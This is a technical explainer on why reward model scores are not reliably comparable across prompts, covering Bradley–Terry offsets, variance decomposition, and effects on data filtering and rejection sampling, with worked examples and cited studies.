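# Comparing reward model scores across different prompts: data filtering, prompt selection and mean reward

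## What a reward score means, and what training leaves undetermined

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. The prompt is what a person sends to a language model, such as a question or a request for a poem, and the response is what the language model writes back. Developers treat a higher score as a sign of a better response. Reward models became a standard tool through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, and finally adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher scores.

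Developers also use the scores outside that procedure, to clean training data, pick prompts and report how good a model is. These uses often involve cross-prompt comparisons, which compare the scores of responses to different prompts. Most reward models learn only from within-prompt comparisons, between responses to the same prompt, and this training doesn't give cross-prompt comparisons a definite meaning.

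### Training on preference pairs

The usual training data consist of preference pairs. A person reads a prompt x with two responses and marks the better one, which gives a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r. To turn such choices into scores, developers rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 for ranking competitors by the results of their matches. Each competitor i has a hidden positive strength p_i, and the chance that i beats j is p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score r makes that chance depend only on the difference between two scores:

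P(y_1 beats y_2, given x) = σ( r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%.

The reward model itself is typically a language model with a small extra layer that converts its final internal state into one number. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss, averaged over all pairs:

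L = −log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) )

The loss is small when the chosen response outscores the rejected one by a wide margin and large when the order is wrong. Now add to every score an amount b(x) that may differ from prompt to prompt but is the same for all responses to one prompt:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + b(x)

r′(x, y_c) − r′(x, y_r) = r(x, y_c) + b(x) − r(x, y_r) − b(x) = r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)

The difference is unchanged, so the probability and the loss are unchanged too. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, states this as a formal proposition and concludes that the zero level of a reward model is arbitrary for each prompt. More preference pairs of the same kind do not help determine b(x), the prompt offset, because it cancels in every pair. The common variants of the loss that account for how strongly the annotator preferred one response do not help either, because they too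 contain only the difference between the two scores.

Training leaves scores much less constrained in reward modelling than in the Bradley-Terry model's original use. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) reports 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons in Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of competing language models. Chains of comparisons link every model to every other, so only one constant is free, and adding 5 to all 130 scores changes no prediction. In reward modelling, a response is typically compared with only one other response to the same prompt. No chain of comparisons links one prompt to another, so each prompt in the dataset has its own free constant. Annotators rarely compare responses to different prompts, though the paper points out that they could and that the mathematics allows it.

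### Two reward models that agree and disagree

This example uses two invented reward models, M and N, and two prompts, "What is 17 × 24?" and "Write a short poem about rain", with two responses each.

| Response | Score from M | Score from N |
|---|---|---|
| "408" (correct) | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| "398" (wrong) | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| The better poem | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| The weaker poem | −0.5 | 1.5 |

N's scores are M's scores minus 3 on the arithmetic prompt and plus 2 on the poem prompt. Both models assign an 88% chance that a person prefers "408" to "398" and a 73% chance that a person prefers the better poem. Each has an average loss of 0.22 on the two pairs. No test built from preference pairs of this kind, however large, can distinguish the two models.

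Across prompts, M ranks both arithmetic answers above both poems, and N does the reverse. A developer who keeps every response that scores above 0.8 will end up with only the two arithmetic answers, one of them wrong, when using M, and only the two poems when using N.

For the same reason, a single score should not be read as the probability that a response is good. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) makes this point about Bradley–Terry reward models and adds that applications that need a real confidence level, such as deciding whether an output is safe to release, require a separate calibration step.

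### How the network fills the gap

A trained network still returns one number for every text, so every prompt ends up with some offset. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, describe a reward model as a separate Bradley–Terry model for each prompt, all combined in one network with shared weights. Their algebra also shows how the offset arises. The score is the product of a weight vector W, which starts out random, and the network's internal state h(x, y) for the prompt and response together. For each training pair, the update to W is proportional to h(x, y_c) − h(x, y_r). Whatever the two states have in common, much of it due to the prompt, cancels out of the update but still affects the score, because the finished network multiplies W by the whole state.

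The offset therefore depends on the random starting values, on how the underlying language model represents the prompt, and on any chance overlap between that representation and the features that training has strengthened. The preference labels can influence the offset as a side effect, but they never specify what it should be. Training also adjusts the deeper layers, which complicates this account but still doesn't provide a target for the offset. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, note that the absolute scale can drift during training for this reason, and they add a penalty on large scores to stabilize it.

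The starting network affects reward scores even where the preference labels constrain them. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared two reward models trained on the same preference data, one built on Meta's Llama and one on Google's Gemma. On a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Gemma-based model's scores rose during training for words like "choice", while the Llama-based model's scores rose for words like "families" and "marriages". Preference pairs can in principle correct a difference like this within a single prompt, but they cannot correct offsets between prompts, so we should expect the starting network to affect those offsets too.

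In practice, offsets are not random. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, found that a simple linear model can predict from the prompt alone much of the variation in the average score a language model will earn, although Bradley–Terry training does not guarantee this. They speculate that a network trained on many prompts, with only a few responses to each, may come to use a single scale because it helps the network generalise. That is plausible, and it is the best reason to think that cross-prompt comparisons are sometimes informative. But a predictable offset can still make comparisons unfair. For example, an offset that rises whenever a prompt contains mathematics would be easy to predict, but it would favour those prompts regardless of how good the responses were.

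### Three reasons for a high score

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) splits a score into the quality of the response, an offset for the prompt, and an error that varies from response to response:

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + b(x) + e(x, y)

We can further split quality q(x, y) into q̄(x), the average quality of the responses that some language model gives to prompt x, and the amount by which y is better or worse than that average. Leaving the error aside, a high score may mean that the response is good compared with other responses to the same prompt, that the prompt is easy to answer well, or that the prompt has a high offset.

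Comparisons between responses to the same prompt measure only their relative quality. The prompt's ease and the offset b(x) are the same for every response to that prompt, so preference pairs cannot distinguish them, but the difference matters to a developer. Ease reflects the quality of the responses. If a language model nearly always answers "What is the capital of France?" correctly, its responses to that prompt deserve high scores. The offset is a by-product of training the reward model, and it does not depend on which language model writes the responses. Ease does, since a prompt that is hard for a small model may be easy for a large one. Subtracting each prompt's average score is an obvious remedy, but a limited one, because it removes ease along with the offset.

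### What equal quality across prompts could mean

To say that M or N has the wrong offsets, we would have to know how good the answer "408" is compared with the better poem, and the ordinary meaning of "good" does not determine that.

Correctness is one possible standard. Lambert describes outcome reward models, which learn from responses that a checker has individually labelled right or wrong. Their output is an estimated probability that a response is correct, so 0.9 has the same intended meaning on every prompt. This standard suits arithmetic but not poetry. User satisfaction can be applied to both. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) train a reward model on real conversations by ordinal regression, which predicts where a response falls on an ordered set of grades. Here the grades represent user satisfaction, inferred from how users reacted. However, a user who is pleased with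 a false answer still counts as satisfied. A third standard is a fixed rating scale, on which annotators grade every response from, say, 0 to 4 for helpfulness.

These standards will sometimes rank the same two responses differently, so a claim that scores are comparable across prompts is incomplete unless it specifies a standard. The test of reward models in *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) requires the user to declare a criterion of quality. The paper's experiments use three criteria: helpfulness ratings, the share of key facts that a summary includes, and compliance with instructions that a program can check.

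### Reward models trained on ratings

Some reward models do have a target for their level. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, whose dataset comes from the chipmaker Nvidia, warn that Bradley–Terry scores are comparable only within a prompt. They train by regression instead: the network predicts the rating h that annotators gave, and the loss is the squared error. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski show what this adds. Write the error on response j as e_j = r_j − h_j. For n responses to one prompt, the average squared error is then

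(1/n) Σ (e_j − ē)² + (r̄ − h̄)²

where a bar marks the average over the prompt's responses. An offset leaves the first term alone, exactly as it does the Bradley–Terry loss. The second term is the squared gap between the prompt's average score and its average rating, and an arbitrary offset makes it grow.

To test whether the second term matters, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise identical networks with the correct average ratings, with the averages shuffled among prompts, and without the term. The training data were 5,239 prompts from HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2, with four rated responses each. They then pooled the responses to 1,123 new prompts and kept each network's top-scoring 30%. At the larger of two network sizes, annotators had rated the responses selected using the correct averages 0.118 points higher, on the 0 to 4 scale, than those selected without the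 term. Yet the network without the term was slightly better at ordering responses to the same prompt, at 76.1% against 75.3%, so being better at comparing responses across prompts evidently does not guarantee being better at comparing them within a prompt.

The standard benchmarks would miss this, because they test only how a model ranks responses to the same prompt. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) compared the two training methods on matched data, using one of these benchmarks, RewardBench. Regression on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 and plain Bradley–Terry training scored 91.5. Bradley–Terry training that gave more weight to strong preferences scored 92.7, or 93.7 when it started from the network trained on ratings. In that last case, the ratings set the initial level of the scores, but the later training does nothing to keep it there. Ratings are also coarse.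 Where two responses had received the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

Ratings also anchor the score only to the raters' habits. Annotators may be more lenient on some prompts than on others, perhaps because they cannot spot mistakes outside their expertise, and a model trained by regression on their ratings will reproduce that leniency. HelpSteer2 filtered out prompts containing code because its annotators lacked the background to judge them, so a model trained only on that dataset has almost no ratings to set the level of its scores on programming tasks.

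How annotators work may also matter. In HelpSteer, one annotator rated each response independently, and about a quarter of the variation in helpfulness ratings was between prompts. In HelpSteer2, at least three annotators rated each response, and they rated the two responses to a prompt one after the other. The share of variation between prompts was close to zero. Rating the responses consecutively may have led annotators to grade them against each other, but the cause is uncertain because the datasets also differ in who did the rating and which models wrote the responses. Whatever the cause, training on absolute ratings clearly doesn't guarantee that a model's scores can be compared across prompts.

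### Where developers compare scores across prompts

The offset doesn't affect best-of-K selection, which chooses the best of several responses to one prompt, because every candidate has the same offset. It can affect data filtering, prompt selection and mean reward, to different degrees.

In threshold filtering, a developer applies one cutoff, called a global threshold, to responses to many prompts and discards those that score below it. A high offset raises the scores of all responses to a prompt, making them more likely to pass, so offsets help determine which prompts and subjects remain in the training data.

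In prompt selection, the developer samples responses to each prompt, scores them, and uses the scores to keep, drop or reorder whole prompts. A rule based on the lowest score for a prompt includes the prompt's offset, but the offset cancels out in a rule based on the gap between the highest and lowest scores.

Developers report mean reward, the average score of a model's responses over a set of prompts, as a measure of the model's quality. Mean reward includes the average offset of those prompts. If two models answer the same prompts and the same reward model scores them, this average offset cancels in the difference between their mean rewards. If the prompts differ, part of that difference may come from the offsets rather than the models.

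## Where differences between prompts come from and how to measure them

A reward model uses the same weights for every prompt, so anything the network represents about a prompt can shift the scores of all responses to it. Developers can use a standard calculation to measure how much scores vary between prompts, but they need evidence from outside the reward model to learn how much of that variation comes from these shifts.

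### How features of the prompt reach the score

The score is the product of the weight vector W and the network's internal state h(x, y). We can divide that state into a part s(x) that all responses to a prompt have in common and a part d(x, y) that differs between them:

r(x, y) = W · s(x) + W · d(x, y)

The first term is the same for every response to a prompt. A language model's internal state represents many features of a text, including its topic, language and length, so the first term can depend on all of them.

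Preference labels on one kind of prompt can create a score offset between other kinds. If annotators who compare answers to household questions tend to choose the one with numbered steps, training gives positive weight to whatever in the network represents numbered steps. Nearly every recipe has numbered steps and hardly any poem does, so the scores of recipes rise relative to those of poems, even though nobody compared a recipe with a poem.

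Expected response length can work the same way. If annotators prefer fuller answers, a reward model trained on their preferences might add 0.3 points per 100 words. Two essays on the same topic will be about equally long, so this bonus hardly affects their order. But an 800-word essay will get about 2.4 points more than an answer to a question that needs only a few words, unless the developer corrects for length.

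Prompt length and language can affect scores more directly, because the reward model processes the prompt along with the response. If nearly all the preference pairs are in English, the level of scores on Finnish prompts should depend on how features learned from English happen to carry over to Finnish. This prediction is based on how reward models work, not on experimental results.

The score equals the length of W times the length of h times the cosine of the angle between them, so the length of the internal state h also affects the score. Hong and colleagues found that the length of W stayed close to 1 during training, while the typical length of h differed between the training data and data with new prompts or new response writers. Types of prompts that produce longer states will tend to get more extreme scores.

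Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured some of these effects. They split 356 single-turn HelpSteer2 prompts at the median length. All 17 models in this test gave lower average scores on the longer half, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations, and for 15 of them the 95% interval excluded zero. Human helpfulness ratings for the two halves differed by only 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. In two splits by topic, the averages differed by less than 0.15 standard deviations, but HelpSteer2 leaves out coding prompts, so task categories may differ more in other datasets.

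They also tried to predict each prompt's average score from the prompt alone. A numerical summary of the prompt's meaning explained 7% to 31% of the variation on prompts not used for fitting, depending on the reward model. Prompt length and the number of conversation turns explained 1% to 24%. These figures probably understate how predictable the averages are, because HelpSteer2 has only two responses per prompt and an average of two scores is noisy.

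The clearest sign that the prompt's text affects the score comes from pairing responses with the wrong prompts. Swapping one wrong prompt for another while keeping the response fixed changed the score about as much as swapping the response did.

### Mao and colleagues: the part that depends only on the response

The numbered steps in the recipe example are a feature of the response, and a network can give them the same bonus whatever the prompt. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate this kind of bonus in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*. They found that when they kept pairs of responses from a reward model's training data but swapped in other prompts from the dataset, the score gaps stayed centred on their original values. Ordinary training permits this because each training pair usually contains different responses, so a network can reduce the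 loss by learning which responses look better in general.

They write the score as a sum:

r(x, y) = r_1(x, y) + r_2(y)

The prompt-free reward r_2 depends only on the response, and the prompt-related reward r_1 is the rest of the reward. In their conference presentation, Mao and colleagues explain that the prompt-free gap between two responses shows which one the reward model would score higher if the prompt were unknown.

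They decide against computing r_2 by averaging a response's score over many prompts, because scores on different prompts may have different scales. In their example, response A scores a million on 0.1% of prompts and 0 on the rest, while response B scores 0 on that 0.1% and 1 on the rest. A's average is 1,000 and B's is 0.999, even though B is better on 99.9% of prompts.

They average preferences instead. For a pair of responses, they compute the score gap Δr(x) under many prompts and look for the number Δr_2 that satisfies

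average over x of σ( Δr(x) − Δr_2 ) = 1/2

Subtracting this number makes the average preference between the two responses even. The left side falls as Δr_2 rises, so a binary search finds the solution by repeatedly testing the midpoint of the possible range and discarding the half that cannot contain it. The rest of the actual gap is the prompt-related gap.

For example, suppose the gaps under three equally weighted prompts are 3, 1 and −1. The prompt-free gap is 1, because subtracting 1 from each gap gives 2, 0 and −2, and σ(2), σ(0) and σ(−2) are 0.88, 0.50 and 0.12, which average one half. If the original prompt is the one with a gap of 3, the prompt-related gap is 3 − 1 = 2.

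Ideally, each prompt's weight would reflect how likely it was to produce both responses. Nobody can compute that for most datasets, so the method gives the original prompt a fixed weight and divides the rest equally among the others. The result depends on these weights. For example, if the original prompt gets all the weight, the whole gap counts as prompt-free.

Mao and colleagues used the split to decide which pairs to train on first. At each step, the reward model trains on pairs with a small prompt-free gap. Pairs with a large gap go back into the pool, where they can be selected again a limited number of times. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench, in percent, over three training runs.

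| Training data | Ordinary training | Their method |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response won 80% of the time | 50.6 | 55.8 |
| Pairs plus copies with a length instruction and reversed labels | 46.4 | 51.6 |
| 300,000 standard pairs, Llama-3-8B | 72 | 82 |

In the reversed-label test, the copies asked for a response as long or as short as possible, whichever favoured the response that had originally lost. Training without these copies reached 52.0, so the method recovered nearly all the loss. On the standard pairs, another method, which adds mismatched prompts and responses to the training data, reached 77. The method also improved the choice among 32 responses to a prompt. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges responses against a baseline, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 35.8% to 44.7%.

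These are substantial improvements, but they concern comparisons within a prompt. The prompt-free reward depends only on the response, whereas the prompt offset depends only on the prompt, so a reward model could have large offsets and no prompt-free reward. Every step of the method uses score gaps, in which the offset cancels, so adding 5 to all the scores on one prompt would not change the results.

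A bonus that depends only on the response can act like a prompt offset when all the responses to a prompt resemble each other. For example, if every response to a recipe request has numbered steps, a bonus for numbered steps raises all their scores, just as an offset would.

### Splitting the variance of scores

To measure how much scores differ between prompts, a developer uses one language model to sample K responses to each of n prompts, scores them all with the reward model, and splits the variance of the scores into between-prompt and within-prompt parts. This example uses invented scores, with n = 3 and K = 4.

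| Prompt | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| "What is 17 × 24?" | 4, 3, 3, 2 | 3 |
| "Write a short poem about rain" | 2.5, 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 1 |
| "How do bicycle gears work?" | 3, 2, 2, 1 | 2 |

The within-prompt variance measures how far scores lie from their own prompt's average. The squared distances add up to 2 for the arithmetic prompt, 5 for the poem and 2 for the gears, or 9 in total. Dividing by n(K − 1), which is also 9, gives

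V_within = 1

Next come the prompt averages, which lie 1 above, 1 below and exactly at the overall average of 2. The usual measure of their spread is

M = K × (1² + (−1)² + 0²) / (n − 1) = 4 × 2 / 2 = 4

Averages of only four scores would differ somewhat by chance even if all prompts had the same underlying level. Removing that contribution gives the between-prompt variance:

V_between = (M − V_within) / K = (4 − 1) / 4 = 0.75

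The intraclass correlation is the between-prompt share of the total:

ICC = V_between / (V_between + V_within) = 0.75 / 1.75 ≈ 0.43

So about 43% of the variance lies between prompts. A share of 1 would mean that all responses to a prompt receive the same score, and a share of 0 would mean that knowing the prompt does not help predict the score. Because the formula involves a subtraction, the estimate can fall slightly below 0 by chance. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) also uses this formula, to check whether language models playing survey respondents answer a repeated question consistently for each simulated person.

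Three prompts are far too few for a real estimate. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used 519 prompts from HelpSteer2 and 378 from HelpSteer, and calculated the same statistic for the human ratings:

| Source of scores | HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer |
|---|---|---|
| Human helpfulness ratings | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| Open reward models and judges | 0.34 to 0.64 (six models) | 0.45 to 0.65 (eighteen models) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a judge | 0.46 | 0.60 |
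| Claude Haiku 5.5 as a judge | 0.50 | 0.55 |

Reward model scores cluster by prompt much more than human ratings do, but the gap does not directly measure the offset. Errors in human ratings add to the variance within prompts, which lowers the share of variance between prompts. Correcting for these errors raises that share on HelpSteer from 0.26 to between 0.32 and 0.55, depending on how reliable the raters are assumed to be. The correction makes no difference on HelpSteer2, but rating responses consecutively may have hidden real differences between prompts in that dataset.

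The intraclass correlation also depends on the scale of the scores. With Llama-3.1-70B as a judge on HelpSteer2, it was 0.32 for the ratings and 0.46 for the ranks of those ratings, though both put the responses in the same order. Small differences in intraclass correlation between two reward models therefore mean little.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski then replaced every prompt with one fixed instruction and rescored the same responses. For the six main reward models, the intraclass correlation on HelpSteer2 was still 0.44 to 0.59. The prompt's text cannot have caused this clustering, since it was the same for every response. Responses to the same original prompt share a subject, a format and often a length, which is evidently enough to give them similar scores.

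### Why the split cannot separate offset from difficulty

A prompt's average score combines the average quality of its responses, q̄(x), with its offset b(x). The between-prompt variance therefore has three components:

V_between = Var(q̄) + Var(b) + 2 Cov(q̄, b)

The calculation gives only their sum. In the example, the arithmetic prompt may have the highest average because the language model is good at arithmetic or because the reward model has a high offset on arithmetic, and the twelve scores would be the same in either case.

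Changing the offsets can give the intraclass correlation almost any value. Adding 10 to every arithmetic score raises it from 0.43 to 0.98. Subtracting 1 from the arithmetic scores and adding 1 to the poem scores makes all three averages equal, and the estimate falls below zero. The reward model predicts the same human preferences in each case. A low intraclass correlation therefore doesn't guarantee that the offsets are small, because offsets that raise the scores on difficult prompts can cancel out real differences in quality.

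Collecting more responses and prompts makes the estimate of the sum more precise but does not separate the offset from the rest of it. Adding a second, stronger language model does not separate them either. The difference between the two models' averages on a prompt shows how much better the stronger one does there, but the offset cancels out of that difference.

A more direct method is to score one stock reply under every prompt, so that only the prompt varies. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski did this with a polite message thanking the user for the question. Its scores correlated with the prompts' usual average scores at between −0.30 and 0.40, depending on the reward model. A stock reply suits some prompts better than others, so its score isn't a pure measure of the offset either.

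*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two language models repeatedly rate responses to 29 questions. It found that 55.3% of the variance was between questions and attributed this part to genuine differences in quality. But this part would also include any tendency of the judges to rate responses to some questions more generously. The other 44.7% is noise, because it comes from repeated ratings of the same responses.

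### Checking scores against verified correctness

When a program can check the responses, the share that pass estimates average quality without relying on the reward model. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski sampled six responses to each of the 541 prompts in IFEval, whose instructions a program can check. They compared keeping the top 30% of all responses by original score with keeping the top 30% by the score minus the average score of the other responses to the same prompt.

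Subtracting the averages lowered the pass rate of kept responses by 6 to 11 percentage points for all six reward models. Removing purely arbitrary offsets should not have lowered it, so the averages must have contained real information about which prompts the language models handled well. They may also have contained some arbitrary offsets, because the result shows only the net effect.

The same data would allow a sharper test, using the 218 prompts on which all six responses passed the check. These prompts have equal average quality by this standard, so any real difference between their average scores must come from the offset or from qualities the checker ignores, such as good writing.

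### Rewording the prompt

A paraphrase asks for the same thing in other words, so a response that suits the original should suit the paraphrase equally well. If the response's score changes, the wording caused the change, provided the task stayed the same. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) splits variance into contributions from the item, the wording and repetition, and requires all versions to keep the same task, content and answer format.

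Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had a language model write three paraphrases of each HelpSteer2 prompt and scored the original responses under all of them. Differences between paraphrases accounted for only 1% to 5% of the variance in scores across seven reward models. A second language model judged that 90% of the paraphrases preserved the task. Fifty prompts were excluded because they had no valid paraphrase, and these tended to be long, with a median of 113 words compared with 40 for the rest. So exact wording seems to be a minor source of variation, at least on shorter prompts.

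This does not show that offsets are small. A paraphrase has the same topic as the original and usually the same language and a similar length, so an offset that depends on any of these affects all versions about equally.

Other paraphrase tests mostly examine rankings, which would not show a change in the offset. *reWordBench* (2025) applies 28 transformations, including paraphrasing, to material from RewardBench. *RMGAP* (2026) writes a prompt to fit each of four responses in different styles, then adds two paraphrases of each prompt to test whether reward models remain consistent.

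*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) comes closer, because it checks whether the verdict on a single recorded sequence of actions changes between equivalent instructions. Purpose-built reward models gave more stable verdicts than general-purpose models that process images and text. But some models were systematically miscalibrated even though their verdicts were stable under paraphrase, and an offset tied to a topic would produce the same pattern.

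### Human ratings across prompts

For tasks that no program can check, developers can compare a reward model's average score on each prompt with the average human rating. HelpSteer is suitable for this because its ratings were independent. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski report a correlation of 0.40 to 0.58 between the two averages across HelpSteer's prompts.

That range is too high because both averages use the same four responses, so a prompt that happened to receive four good ones will be high on both. When the scores came from one half of the responses and the ratings from the other, the correlation fell to between 0.22 and 0.31. Human ratings of the two halves correlated at only 0.38, so the reward models did fairly well given how little data there was per prompt.

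Most of the clustering by prompt remained when the fixed instruction replaced the actual prompts, but the correlation with human ratings, with all four responses in both averages, fell from 0.40–0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15. The clustering that comes from the responses alone therefore has little to do with what annotators considered helpful. The useful part of the differences between prompts seems to depend on matching the response to the actual prompt.

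Results were much worse on Reddit posts, which had votes instead of ratings. With separate halves again, the correlation was 0.00 to 0.09 for reward models and 0.54 for the votes themselves. Votes also depend on how many people saw a post, so a low correlation does not necessarily mean that the reward models misjudged quality.

### Training on comparisons between prompts

If an annotator compares response y_1 to prompt x_1 with response y_2 to prompt x_2, the predicted probability depends on

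r(x_1, y_1) − r(x_2, y_2)

which includes b(x_1) − b(x_2). Such labels give the difference between two offsets a target. Sun and colleagues recommend training on these labels, but for another reason: they expect annotators to make fewer mistakes.

Their argument starts from the assumption that the quality of responses to a prompt follows a normal, or Gaussian, distribution. Let V_within now be the variance of quality within a prompt, and V_between the variance of average quality between prompts. The difference in quality between two random responses then has variance

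2 V_within for the same prompt

2 (V_within + V_between) for two random prompts

So cross-prompt pairs tend to differ more, and larger differences are easier to see. If the true difference is Δ, the chance of a correct label is σ(β|Δ|), where β measures the annotator's skill and β = 0 means guessing. With β = 1 and both variances at 0.5, annotators label about 67% of same-prompt pairs and 73% of cross-prompt pairs correctly. Sun and colleagues prove that the advantage holds for other symmetric, single-peaked distributions if accuracy rises with the difference at a diminishing rate.

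One study compared reward models trained on pairs of responses to the same prompt with reward models trained on pairs of responses to randomly chosen prompts. The researchers used two datasets from Anthropic, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness, with responses from six language models. For each combination of dataset and language model, they trained both kinds of reward model on 40,000 labelled pairs and used them to choose the best of 500 responses to each new prompt. The reward models trained on pairs from random prompts chose better responses.

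Cross-prompt pairs helped more when the same-prompt responses were closer in quality. When each same-prompt pair contained the two middle-ranked responses out of ten, training on those pairs often failed to produce a useful reward model, and cross-prompt pairs helped a great deal. When each contained the best and worst of ten, cross-prompt pairs added little but did no evident harm. Randomly chosen same-prompt pairs had quality gaps close to those of the middle-ranked pairs, which suggests that cross-prompt pairs would also help with ordinary preference data.

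However, the labels came from an existing reward model with simulated errors, not from people. The experiments treated this model's scores as true quality on every prompt, so any offsets between prompts counted as real differences in quality. The argument also depends on the assumption that accuracy is determined only by the size of the difference, not by whether the prompts match, and the experiments were designed to satisfy it. The final test chose among responses to the same prompt, so it showed that cross-prompt labels improve within-prompt ranking but did not test whether they produce correct offsets.

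People may well find responses harder to compare across prompts than within one. Two annotators may disagree about whether "408" or a poem about rain is better because they apply different standards. Some may choose the subject they consider more important, and a reward model trained on their labels would learn that preference as an offset in its scores. Before relying on such labels, a developer could have several people judge the same cross-prompt pairs and measure how often they agree.

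## Keeping only responses that score above a cutoff

Language models can generate far more training data than people can check, so developers use reward models to decide which of it to keep. In rejection sampling, a common procedure, a developer samples several responses, keeps those that a reward model scores highly, and fine-tunes a language model on them. The prompt offset has no effect on which responses are kept if each is compared only with other responses to the same prompt, but it can have a large effect if responses to all prompts are compared together.

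### Selecting from each prompt or from the whole pool

Lambert divides rejection sampling into stages. The developer first chooses a reward model and a set of prompts. Reusing prompts from an earlier round of fine-tuning is simplest, but the language model may overfit to them. The language model then writes several responses to each prompt, and settings such as the sampling temperature control how much these vary. The reward model scores every response, the developer selects the best, and the language model trains on these as it would on human-written answers.

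Lambert describes two ways to select the best responses. The developer can keep the top response to each prompt, or pool the responses to all prompts and keep the highest-scoring ones. These invented scores show the difference.

| Prompt | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What is 17 × 24?" | 3.1 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| "Solve 3x + 5 = 20" | 2.9 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
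| "Write a short poem about rain" | 0.4 | 1.6 | −0.3 | 0.8 |
| "Suggest a name for a bakery" | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 0.6 |

Best-of-K selection with K = 4 keeps one response per prompt, with scores of 3.1, 2.9, 1.6 and 1.9, which average 2.4. The four highest scores in the whole pool are 3.1, 2.9, 2.8 and 2.7, which average 2.9. However, all four of those responses are to mathematics prompts, so keeping only them leaves no writing in the training set.

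If we subtract 2 from every score in the two mathematics rows, the reward model still makes the same prediction for every pair of responses to the same prompt, and best-of-K selection still keeps the same four responses. But the four highest-scoring responses in the pool are now three writing responses and one arithmetic answer.

A global threshold is a form of pooled selection, because it applies one cutoff to the responses to every prompt. Some developers fix the cutoff itself, such as 0.7, and others fix the fraction to keep, such as the top quarter. Keeping a fixed fraction selects the same responses even if a constant is added to every score, but offsets that differ between prompts can still change which responses are kept.

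### Why RAFT ranks responses within each prompt

*RAFT* (reward ranked fine-tuning; Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) uses best-of-K selection, partly because the prompt affects the score. In each round, the language model writes K responses to each of b prompts, the reward model picks the highest-scoring response to each prompt, and the language model trains on those b responses. The next round starts from the improved language model.

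Their reward model was a Bradley–Terry model trained on about 112,000 preference pairs from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. They write that because such training ranks only responses to the same prompt, the prompt has a large effect on the score and "the comparison across different prompts is meaningless". For cases where scores are comparable, they describe a pooled version that samples one response to each prompt and keeps the highest-scoring 1/K of the batch.

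Comparing scores across prompts is "meaningless" in the sense that the training does not guarantee the scores are comparable, but Dong and colleagues did not measure how informative such comparisons are in practice. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's test on checkable instructions suggests that they can be quite informative, since subtracting each prompt's average score made the selected responses worse.

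Dong and colleagues also note that pooled selection uses samples more efficiently. If there are no offsets and the scores on every prompt follow the same normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the best of four responses to a prompt scores 1.03 above the mean on average, while the top quarter of a large pool averages 1.27 above it. Both methods keep one response in four, but pooled selection can take three good responses to one prompt and none to another, whereas best-of-K selection must take one from every prompt, even if all the candidates are bad. For this reason, some developers also drop whole prompts according to their scores.

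Dong and colleagues also tested RAFT on deliberately corrupted scores. In one version, they shifted all the scores on each of a random fifth of the prompts by −0.75, −0.25, 0.5 or 1, and added random noise to the score of every response. RAFT with K = 32 performed about as well as it had without the corruption. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that uses the size of the score, learned more slowly and ended with lower true scores. RAFT compares each response only with others to the same prompt, so the shifts could not have affected it, and its result shows only that it also tolerates the random noise.

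### How a global threshold changes the topic mix

Suppose a dataset contains N responses, a fraction s_t of which belong to topic t, and a fraction p_t of that topic's responses score above the cutoff. Then N × s_t × p_t responses from the topic remain. Dividing by the total number that remain gives the topic's new share:

new share of t = s_t p_t / Σ_u s_u p_u

where the sum covers all topics u. A topic's share after filtering is therefore proportional to its original share times its pass rate. If every topic has the same pass rate, the topic mix stays the same however strict the cutoff is.

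Take two equally common topics, A and B. The scores in each follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, but topic A has an offset of 0 and topic B an offset of 1. The responses are equally good in both. A developer keeps the top 25% overall, so the cutoff c must satisfy

½ [1 − Φ(c)] + ½ [1 − Φ(c − 1)] = 0.25

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The solution is c ≈ 1.26. About 10% of topic A's responses score above 1.26, as do about 40% of topic B's, whose mean is only 0.26 below the cutoff. Topic B's new share is

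0.5 × 0.397 / (0.5 × 0.103 + 0.5 × 0.397) ≈ 0.79

So topic B grows from half of the data to about 79%, even though its responses are no better. The shift depends heavily on how much data the developer keeps:

| Kept overall | Cutoff | Pass rate, topic A | Pass rate, topic B | New share of topic B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
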